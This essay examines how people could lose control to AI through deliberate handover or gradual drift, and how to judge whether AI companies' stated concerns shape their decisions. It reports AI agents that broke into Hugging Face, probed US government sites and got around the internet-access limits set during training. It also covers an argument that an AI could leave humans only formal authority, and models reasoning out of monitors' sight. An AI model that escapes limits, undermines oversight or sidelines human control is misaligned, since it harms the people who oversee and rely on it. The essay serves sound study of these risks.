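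This is a fair challenge to Sparrow in the ideal case, but it is less reassuring about any AI that a company might build. God is perfectly good by definition, whereas people can only observe that an AI has chosen well so far. After years of leaving their decisions to it, they may also have become worse at judging whether it still does. A guarantee of good treatment would answer the worry about being treated badly, but nobody can give one, and it wouldn't be enough for people who, like Sparrow, want a say in their own lives.

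### How institutions could stop needing people

Sparrow assumes a superintelligence that could overpower everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over society without any AI rebelling or even suddenly becoming much more capable.

They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. They say the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society where it didn't apply.

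The clearest example is states, which have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This helped push them to educate their people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Oil states show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. In the economy, workers' pay has made up around 60% of US output for more than a century, and most of that output is for consumers, who have money to spend largely because they work.

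If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it. Those that keep people in charge will tend to lose to those that don't, so control would pass to AI gradually, without anyone deciding to hand it over. Even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks, institutions as a whole may have less and less reason to serve people. These changes would reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion.

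Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over the economy and the state. Caretaking AI would look like this if it worked well. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The researchers compare people who no longer have any part in economic decisions to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

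They also argue that the obvious remedy, paying everyone an income out of AI profits, would solve less than it seems to. It would replace the lost wages, but people would lose political influence because they would rely on the state for their living while the state no longer relied on them for taxes.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose control of AI even without competition. It starts from the premise that people's power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. So a single AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare could find it rational to leave people with formal authority but no real power. If this is right, building an AI that really cares about people would not be enough to keep them in charge.

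### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that everyone would lose out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that some people get income from shares, land and companies as well as wages. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own these assets. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone.

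Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though the technical problem of aligning AI has been solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a serious objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it does much less to answer the fear of dependence. Someone who owns nothing and has no job has little to bargain with, whether AI systems or a few hundred shareholders control the economy.

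Ownership may also be less secure than Davidson's argument requires. Property is worth having only while a state enforces the owner's rights. Today, people who lose their savings can usually go back to work, but they couldn't in an economy that didn't need their labour. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends it. However, English kings gave up much of their power only after a civil war and a revolution, so their history is a poor example of power being lost unnoticed.

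Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society can respond to problems as they emerge. Waiting makes sense when people will still be able to act later, but as dependence grows, their ability to act may shrink. Davidson himself describes a scenario in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and he says he found the threat more convincing than he had expected after trying to make the best case for it.

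Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, the feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret new technologies, organise against them and change how others use them, so the future is likely to have more turning points than a steady decline allows for.

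Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others, and that states with AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. Even so, Jedlička is surely right that a good deal of conflict is likely. But strikes and tax revolts work because someone needs the workers and the taxes, so resistance would be most effective early on. Jedlička doesn't predict a happy ending, though, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause some of the worst upheavals.

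### The case for letting AI provide

Some people would welcome caretaking AI. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". There is some sense in this. A lot of paid work is dull, exhausting or bad for people's backs, and many of those who do it would stop if they could afford to. Plenty of children, retired people and rich people who have never worked live well without earning a living.

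Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, adds that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and hardly anyone now thinks this was bad. Barnett asked whether a peaceful decline in human power could be good from an impartial point of view. This is a different question from whether it would be good for the people who lose power, who in this comparison are the aristocrats.

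He also compares people in an AI-run economy to today's retirees, who live on savings, investments and state benefits. The rich, the retired and children all live without earning, but their positions are very different. Rich people can replace an adviser they dislike, so not having a wage doesn't make them less independent. Retired people usually have a legal right to their pensions, and they vote in large numbers.

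Young children depend on their parents, and most people accept this because parents generally love their children, courts can step in when they don't, and childhood ends. Good parents also teach their children to manage without them. Caretaking AI could do the same for adults, but a company that made money from their reliance would have little reason to build it that way.

These examples largely answer the fear of losing income from work, as long as people own assets or have an enforceable right to payments. They also partly answer the fear of losing skills. Few people miss washing sheets by hand, and people with more free time could keep up the skills they care about, as amateur sailors do even though boats now have engines. But freedom from work does little for someone already attached to an AI companion, except perhaps give them more time to meet other people.

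The loss of political influence is harder to answer. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which discusses software for public deliberation, argues that Athenian citizens had time to govern themselves because slaves did much of the work, and that machines could now free up that time without slavery. It does not predict that this will happen, because how people use freed time depends on the institutions around them. Athens also needed its citizens to fight in its army and row its warships, not only to give their opinions.

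Today's retirees, similarly, live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to retire one day themselves. If nobody worked, retirees would lose those allies, and their pensions would depend on the goodwill of a government that did not need any of them.

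## Handing decisions to AI by choice, by drift or by losing the ability to refuse

People could live on payments from a government that doesn't need them and still have human rulers. This would be a handover only if AI, rather than people, made the major decisions about society.

Suppose a city council lets an AI set its budget every year and binds itself to accept the result. Its finance officers still draw up their own budget for practice, and the council can end the arrangement with a vote. The council has handed over a major decision without becoming dependent. Now suppose a country's ministers make every political decision themselves, but one company's AI runs the hospitals and the power grid, and nobody remembers how to run them without it. The country is badly dependent and will have to pay whatever the company charges, even though it hasn't handed over its political decisions.

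People might choose to hand decisions to AI, deciding that it should have the final say. They might also drift into it by delegating one small decision after another, without ever deciding to hand over all of them. Or they might lose the ability to refuse, because the AI has become too capable to stop or because nobody else can do the work. Dependence can make a handover permanent. For example, a city council that had given AI control of its budget and dismissed its finance officers would struggle to take the budget back, even if it voted to.

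### How the term spread in Silicon Valley

Much of the debate in November refers back to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a newsletter essay published on the 11th. Teslo writes that she had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who was building AI at a large lab, told her that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. His greatest fear was that everyone might die.

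Teslo calls the view "handoverism". In the version she describes, people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She asks what democracy would mean there and when most of humanity is supposed to have consented.

According to Williams, Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. This is one newcomer's impression, not a survey. It is also easy to confuse expecting a handover with wanting one; the man at the lab expected it but didn't want it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the view a "silent consensus", but he told Axios that people who hold it "don't always think it's good" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has denied that such a consensus exists.

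### The case for choosing a handover

Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, defends handing decisions to AI under certain conditions. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning that it wants what they would want it to want. He writes that he would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and suggests simply prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

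The argument is stronger than it may sound, because overruling an AI that really is wiser than people and really does care about them will usually make things worse. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI meets these conditions. Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" also leaves unclear who must be satisfied. A few hundred engineers might be satisfied long before anyone else had seen the evidence, and a mistake might be impossible to undo.

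Mills reports a more everyday version of the argument, in which people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and should likewise let AI decide wherever it demonstrably does better. But nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths make for better driving, and a city that regrets allowing self-driving cars can ban them. Choosing a society's direction is different, since people hold elections largely because they disagree about which direction would be better.

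An article from the research organisation Forethought gives a different reason for trusting AI with moral questions. Its author worries about AI systems "locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans", and would prefer any handover to go to systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these depart from current practice. The author points out that one can accept this view and still oppose handover. The worry is reasonable, because most past generations held some moral beliefs that now seem terrible. But an AI that revises its ethics may also reach conclusions that people would reject on reflection, and people would then need to be able to overrule it.

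### Altman and Brockman at the DealBook Summit

On 18 November, two days after his appearance in Menlo Park, Altman spoke at the New York Times' DealBook Summit alongside Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме* (Сизов, 2026) gives a fairly full account in Ukrainian. Altman said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly claim that a gradual handover to AI will or should happen. Speaking for himself and Brockman, he called such a handover a "terrible idea".

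Altman also said that a handover could happen by accident as well as deliberately. He said the difficulty was preventing it, given the pressures on OpenAI and what other companies might try. He and Brockman share that goal, but EconoTimes reports that they disagree about the risks and what it would take to prevent a loss of control.

Brockman expects OpenAI to need new ways to monitor its models. Researchers can currently often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, but more capable models increasingly do complex tasks without writing their reasoning down. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026), he also said that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a quarter of the engineers on OpenAI's production systems temporarily stopped building new features to work on safety.

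That probably required some sacrifice from OpenAI, and better monitoring should help it catch models that disobey. But society could drift into handing over decisions even if AI obeys perfectly. If a health ministry lets an AI decide which treatments to fund, and the AI does exactly as the ministry asks, monitoring for misconduct won't flag anything.

### Wang on losing the ability to steer

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X on 22 November, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Wang took the proof as a sign that AI would soon be "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better successors with little or no human help. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he thought it unlikely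 that people could control AI that improved itself without constraint, or AI "1000x smarter" than humans in every field.

If AI designs its own successors, people have to check each new generation before the next one arrives. Kanchwala writes in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang expects research to move faster than people can understand or monitor. People would then have lost control without agreeing to give it up, because those nominally in charge could still say no but wouldn't know what they were refusing, and their refusal might have no effect.

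Wang criticised the industry's "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable, and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He believed a future in which people have more say was possible, but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". If he is right about self-improvement, the industry would have to change course while people can still keep up.

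Yann LeCun doubts that current systems are anywhere near this point. He points to the weaknesses of self-driving cars and robots, and says that AI still fails at many routine tasks that even children can handle. EconoTimes describes him as Meta's chief AI scientist, but he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company.

These failures are real, but recursive self-improvement mainly requires skill in mathematics, programming and research, where AI has advanced fastest. A system that can't clear a dinner table might still help to design a better system. LeCun's objection also does little to reduce the concern about drift. A government could put an AI in control of its benefits system even if the AI couldn't drive a car, and a less capable AI would make more mistakes in that role.

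### Amodei's line between tasks and government

On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination".

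Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task by itself. He was happy in principle for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a piece of software. But he called government by AI a "terrible idea", as Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports. He and Altman used that phrase within a week of each other.

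Amodei doesn't think AI should take over every task that is acceptable to delegate. He said that companies may need to slow or stop some automation if it threatens too many jobs, and that AI building new AI needs meaningful human supervision. A Chinese account of the post, ifeng's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), adds that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they keep understanding and controlling what matters to them.

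Not all of his critics believe him. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Mills had collected several of these remarks. In February, for example, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI distributes resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on principles derived from human values. In early November, Altman said on X that OpenAI opposed reducing people to tasks that AI considers worthy of reward, probably alluding to this essay.

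The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Amodei's post with his other public statements and found them consistent. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also calls Mills's framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI coding tool lets it make some decisions. The remark about life-critical cases fits Amodei's line if he meant things like driving, and Mills herself reports him saying that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where AI would decide better. The remark about rewards is harder to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, though Amodei may have been describing a possible economy without recommending it.

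Lovely (2026) makes a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that building machines to replace people is itself undemocratic: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." The larger the change a company predicts, the less convincing it is to say that customers consented by buying the product. Nobody voted for the tractor, and most people are glad to have it, but its makers didn't expect it to replace human work in general.

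### Benefit payments, laws and weapons

An AI that pays benefits has to do more than apply Parliament's rules to each claim, because those rules have gaps. Officials have to decide, for example, whether two people who share a flat are a couple, or whether someone has looked hard enough for work. A harsh official affects only some claimants, but a single AI that settles such a question for every claim in the country has in effect made a rule that no parliament passed.

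Appeals would help only if the people who hear them can disagree with the AI in practice. An official who must approve 200 decisions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, enough to read a summary that the AI probably wrote. By Amodei's distinction, this system could count as a task when it starts and as government a few years later, even if its formal role stays the same.

A benefits system can go badly wrong even when the government hasn't handed its decisions to AI. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, in the late 2010s, a computer averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, and the government used the results to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who didn't owe it. But ministers had chosen the method, claimants challenged it in court, and the government had to abandon it. If the government had handed those decisions to AI, abandoning the system would be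 harder, because there might be nobody in the ministry who could explain what the AI was doing or offer another way to pay people.

Drafting laws is hard to classify for another reason. Legislators rarely write bills themselves, and few people think this puts the professional drafters in charge, since the drafters follow instructions and the legislators can vote no. An AI could do the same job. But if it drafted most laws, at a length no one could read, legislators would probably use AI to tell them what they were voting on, and would keep their formal authority with little idea how they were using it.

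How often legislators reject AI drafts wouldn't show whether they had handed decisions to the AI, because good drafts deserve to pass. A better test would be to slip a clause that contradicts their instructions into a practice bill and see whether anyone notices. If they usually missed such clauses, the AI would be deciding some of what bills say as well as drafting them.

Mills also quotes Amodei as saying in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. Shooting down an incoming missile is a tightly bounded task, but choosing which people to kill is an exercise of state power, however brief. The size of a task is therefore a poor guide to which side of the line it falls on. A better test is whether people have settled the questions of value beforehand and can understand and change the results.

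### Whether rejecting a handover prevents drift

Altman, Wang and Amodei all reject deliberately handing decisions to AI. This does some good, because lobbying for a law that gives an AI the final say would be awkward for any of them, and their own employees could quote them against it.

It does much less about drift. Each step in the benefits example is a delegation that Amodei's line could allow, so people can object to handover throughout and still find no single step to refuse. The pressures that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would push them towards the next step anyway. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes a similar point in a remark Mowshowitz reproduces: "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". In roon's view, organisations that give more of themselves to AI tend to succeed, whatever their original aims.

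AI companies may be furthest along in handing decisions to AI. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic intended to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reading its results and reviewing its reports. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. This figure shows how much of a company's work can pass to AI while its chief executive sincerely opposes a handover. It doesn't show that people there have lost control, because writing code is not the same as deciding what to build.

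Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no plan for avoiding handover. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. These could address Wang's worry if the labs agreed to them and kept to them, but they would not stop a ministry from drifting into dependence on an AI well below the limit.

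Measures against drift would have to address how small steps add up. Apollo Research, a safety lab, wants companies to report to government how much of the relevant work they have automated, which would at least let outsiders see the drift happening. Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid its systems to resist shutdown. This would preserve the power to refuse in one sense, because people could still switch the systems off, but a ministry that can't pay pensions without its AI won't do so.

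People would also need to stay able to do the work. A commenter on the forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that a successful handover makes this harder. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss of human skill, and keeping capable people in reserve looks like a waste of money. The commenter concludes that people must maintain their competence just when it seems least necessary, but doesn't say how. A benefits office, for example, could have its staff decide one claim in fifty without the AI. The staff would be slower and might make more mistakes, and the office would probably make this one of its first cuts when its budget shrank.

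## How to tell whether a concern shapes a company's decisions

If the benefits office still has its staff decide one claim in fifty after a budget cut, that is better evidence of its concern for their skills than any policy document. AI companies' choices are harder to interpret, because outsiders can usually see what a company did but not what it would have done without the concern.

### Making a difference to the choice

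A concern shapes a decision if it changes the decision, even slightly. For example, managers might release a product three months late because they worry about dependence.

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that does the accounts of small firms. It builds an export tool that lets customers take their records, and everything the assistant has learnt about their business, to a competitor. Its managers may sincerely have feared that customers would become dependent. But if a large customer had asked for the tool, or a regulator was about to require it, the company would have built it anyway, and the fear made no difference to the decision.

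Nobody can observe what a company would have decided if its leaders had not been concerned about dependence. Outsiders can compare the company with a rival whose leaders never mention dependence, but two companies usually differ in many other ways. Internal documents would be more useful, though they tend to emerge years later, through leaks or lawsuits, and managers who expect outsiders to read meeting minutes may write them with those readers in mind. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on what a company says and does in public.

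### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. Such messages can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy, the sender in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Under the conditions the paper studies, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything if the two want the same thing, but it conveys no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

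The interests of OpenAI and the public partly overlap. Both would lose if an AI system escaped human control, so Altman's statements about that danger may carry some information. Their interests diverge more over dependence, because customers who can't leave are good for OpenAI's revenue. A company would want the public to believe it worries about dependence whether or not it does.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how people can convince others when words alone won't. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which is which. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 without studying.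 A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the more productive workers therefore study, and the employer can identify them by their education, even though it hasn't made anyone more productive. The employer would learn nothing if it required less than 1 unit, because everyone would study, or more than 2, because nobody would.

The expense of a step is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a company cares. A step is informative if a company that doesn't care would find it harder to justify than one that does. The export tool might lose both companies the same sales, but the company that wants its customers to be free to leave also gets something it values.

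CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in 2023 and listed four kinds of cost. A company that publicly promises an export tool ties its hands, because breaking the promise would damage its reputation. The money it spends on building the tool is a sunk cost. Paying an auditor every year to confirm that the tool works would be an instalment cost. Investing in AI models whose workings are easier to understand is a reducible cost, which the company pays at the start but can recover later. A public statement can therefore be costly too, if it is specific enough for outsiders to catch the company breaking it.

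Such promises may become less reliable over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty large enough to deter a country today may seem trivial once AI has made that country much more powerful. The country's aims may also change, or people with different aims may take over.

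Both problems apply to companies. A promise to let customers leave is especially easy to break, because their threat to go elsewhere weakens as they come to rely on the product. Customers would be safer with something the company can't easily take back, such as a file format that its rivals already use.

### Four signs

A step is better evidence that a concern shapes a company's decisions if the company promised it beforehand and gave something up to take it, if outsiders can check it, and if it addresses only that concern.

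The sacrifice has to be large for the company making it. A $10 million grant to study dependence would mean a lot to a university department and very little to OpenAI. Losing time or freedom can matter more than losing money, particularly to a company racing its competitors.

Promising a step beforehand matters because a large company makes so many decisions that some will fit almost any account of its motives. A company that closes an unprofitable companion app can say afterwards that it was worried about lonely users. That explanation would be far more convincing if the company had said a year earlier what level of user attachment would make it close the app, and had then closed it at that level while it was still making money.

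If outsiders can check a step, they can also learn from a company's silence about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If the accounting company could easily let an auditor test its export tool but refuses, customers have some reason to suspect that the tool works badly.

AI companies' record on voluntary promises suggests that outsiders need to check whether companies keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments from 2023. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. Companies did particularly badly on third-party reporting and on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The paper recommends clearer commitments that the public can verify.

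The requirement that a step address this concern and no other is the hardest to meet. Spence notes that a signal may reveal one kind of ability and not another, because its cost may be related to only one of them. Spending on secure test environments can show that a company takes rogue AI seriously, but it reveals little about the company's concern about dependence. The export tool is better evidence because it does nothing to prevent rogue behaviour, but it may have other purposes, such as satisfying a competition regulator, so steps meet this requirement to varying degrees.

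### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented figures, someone thinks it 50% likely that concern about dependence shapes a company's decisions, then hears its chief executive call dependence a serious worry. The chief executive would be 90% likely to say this if the concern shaped those decisions and 80% likely if it didn't. The second figure is high because companies have other reasons to say it. For instance, when Altman said in August that the industry had explained its benefits badly, a backlash against AI companies and data centre construction was already rising, according to the Washington Examiner.

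By Bayes' theorem, the statement raises the probability only slightly, from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 53%.

Now suppose the company instead takes a costly step, which is 40% likely if the concern shapes its decisions and 10% likely if it doesn't. The probability rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. The step is informative because the company is four times as likely to take it if the concern shapes its decisions, even though it probably wouldn't take it in either case.

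Repeating the statement adds little evidence, because a company that has a reason to say something once usually has the same reason to say it again. If each statement were independent evidence, ten of them would raise the probability to about 76%.

If the company never takes the costly step, the probability that the concern shapes its decisions falls only from 50% to 40%, because most concerned companies wouldn't have taken it either. Critics therefore can't conclude much from one missing step. They would have a stronger case if a company had passed up many different opportunities to act on its concern, especially inexpensive ones.

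### Ethics washing and the oil companies

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) use "ethics washing" for cases in which ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". They analysed what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on its website used the word "ethics" or a variant of it. In 2024, the articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. The researchers conclude that there was significant ethics washing.

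Word counts can't establish whether a concern shapes a company's decisions. Wilfley and colleagues define ethics washing in a way that depends on whether anything binds the company, but they didn't compare the company's words with its decisions. A company could write about safety 687 times and be sincere each time. Counts can also mislead. Mentions of "policy" peaked at 143 in 2017 largely because, in reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues call for research on how companies' statements correspond to their technical practices.

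Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) made that comparison for four oil companies in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*. For the years 2009 to 2020, they counted climate-related words in annual reports, scored pledges and actions separately, and examined where the companies' money came from and where it went.

Talk about climate and clean energy grew sharply, especially at BP and Shell. BP used words related to a transition 50 times in 2009 and 418 times in 2020. Pledges increased too, but actions lagged behind them at all four companies in most years. Shell pledged to invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but published a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion. BP pledged in its 2019 report to invest less in fossil fuels, but in the same year it expanded the area where it could explore for them by 58,000 square kilometres. The researchers conclude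 that none of the four was really changing its business.

However, the companies' talk was of some use as a guide to their actions. BP and Shell talked more than the two American companies and also did more. A reader of the companies' annual reports could have guessed which ones would act, but would have badly overestimated how much. ExxonMobil's total score for actions never rose above zero, but Li and colleagues report that it kept a 2017 pledge to cut methane emissions by 15% and the burning of waste gas by 25% by 2020. This pledge was unusually easy to check. It may also have been cheap to keep, since a company can sell the methane it doesn't leak.

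Oil companies are an imperfect comparison for AI companies because a full move to clean energy would make many oilfields worthless, while an AI company could do a lot to reduce dependence and still sell its main product. The oil companies' record is a reason to be cautious about pledges in general, but it isn't enough to predict what OpenAI will do.

### Four cases that look alike

Suppose the accounting company's chief executive says she worries about dependence, but the company never builds the export tool. She may not be worried, and may claim to be only because customers like to hear it. She may be worried, but nobody mentions it when the managers settle their plans. The managers may consider her concern and decide the money would do more good elsewhere. Or they may want to build the tool but believe they can't afford to unless their competitors do the same.

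One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether a company takes steps that cost it almost nothing, such as letting customers download their records as plain text. A company that weighs dependence against profit should still take such steps. If a company won't, its concern is probably insincere or ignored. Outsiders will struggle to tell which, and customers find it equally hard to leave either way. But the remedies differ, because a company that ignores a sincere concern might improve if someone had to assess dependence before every launch, whereas one whose concern is insincere would probably treat the assessment as paperwork.

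If a company considers a concern but gives other factors more weight, the concern hasn't shaped that decision, because the company would have made the same choice without it. The concern should still change other decisions where less is at stake. Critics should therefore look at a series of decisions and ask the company for an example in which the concern changed the outcome.

A company that says it can't act alone should support rules that would bind everyone, itself included. ExxonMobil made this kind of argument in 2020, when it said that other producers would make up the difference if individual companies cut production. It had supported carbon pricing by governments since at least 2009, which counts in its favour. But it didn't consistently use a carbon price in its own investment decisions until 2017, and Li and colleagues cite research showing that the largest oil companies spent millions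 on lobbying to delay or weaken climate policy. AI companies also say that none of them can stop alone, and outsiders can ask them for the same kind of evidence.

Altman weighed AI's harms against its benefits unusually openly in an interview with Decoded, Politico's new technology podcast, in early October 2026. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) reports that he contrasted OpenAI with "some of the stricter AI safety people", saying that OpenAI believes the world should accept some harm in return for AI's benefits and for "people having the agency". He said that OpenAI's preference for lighter regulation comes with accepting that harm. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, quotes him as saying "I wouldn't take a trade" that guaranteed no major hacks, scams or misuse. His reason was that people will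 do vastly more good than harm with the technology.

Altman said, however, that the world should not accept catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, adds that he rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

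In the published extracts, Altman doesn't say whether dependence is a harm to accept or a risk to rule out. It could be either. A bookkeeper who forgets how to do long division has lost little, but a country that can no longer run its hospitals without one company's AI has lost a good deal of control. Dependence is also hard to weigh against AI's benefits when it builds up in small steps, each of which may seem worth taking.

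The interview is somewhat better evidence than a promise to keep everyone safe, because it is unpopular to tell people that they should put up with harm. Gary Marcus replied that Altman was "saying the quiet part out loud", and that the public was supposed to suffer so that AI companies could become rich and powerful. But Altman was also arguing for the lighter regulation that OpenAI wants, so the remark wasn't entirely against his interests. OpenAI may also be tempted to count its product's harms too lightly, because it gets the revenue while the harms fall largely on other people. A decision to give up something valuable would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's September pause in training may be such evidence of concern about loss of control, but it wasn't about dependence.

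### Reputation and rivals

Companies may also take costly steps to improve their reputation or to hold back competitors. Outsiders can allow for this by subtracting those gains from the cost of each step. Spence also accounts for other benefits that education may bring, such as status, by adding them to the wage.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the export tool would lose the accounting company $10 million in sales, and that a company concerned about dependence would pay $6 million for the good the tool does. If the tool also brings in $5 million in goodwill, the concerned company builds it, since $11 million is more than $10 million, and an unconcerned company doesn't. If the goodwill is worth $12 million, both companies build it, and customers can't tell from the tool which one is concerned. A costly step is therefore better evidence of concern when it attracts little publicity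 than when the company announces it on stage.

Doubts about a company's motive weaken the evidence but don't necessarily make it worthless. If wanting a good reputation makes an unconcerned company 20% likely to take the costly step in the earlier calculation, instead of 10%, the step raises the probability that the company is concerned from 50% to 67%, rather than to 80%. The step is worthless as evidence only if an unconcerned company is just as likely to take it as a concerned one.

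Many customers would be satisfied with a company that built its tool only to please them. But the company has the least reason to please them when they most need protection, because by then they can no longer leave.

A desire to hinder competitors plausibly explains some safety measures. For example, a large company might welcome expensive mandatory tests that smaller companies can't afford. That motive doesn't explain an export tool well, because the tool makes it easier for competitors to win the company's customers. A small company might still build one out of self-interest, because it has few customers to lose and many to gain if the whole industry follows. The tool is much better evidence of concern when the market leader builds it before any law requires it.

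Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it was powerful enough to break its promises, and even a market leader could be generous to customers until they could no longer manage without it. Outsiders would learn more by checking whether the export tool still worked ten years later, when most small firms no longer employed anyone who could do the accounts.

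## What the companies decided about training and releasing models

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the company's second halt in three months. The earlier one lasted two weeks and covered only some aspects of training, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. A frontier lab that stops training loses time to its rivals, so these decisions are a good place to look at whether a company had made an earlier promise, sacrificed something real, gave outsiders a way to check, and had a purpose that only one concern explains.

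### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI stopped training frontier models because an AI agent in training had got around the limits on its internet access. It resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access for the models during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

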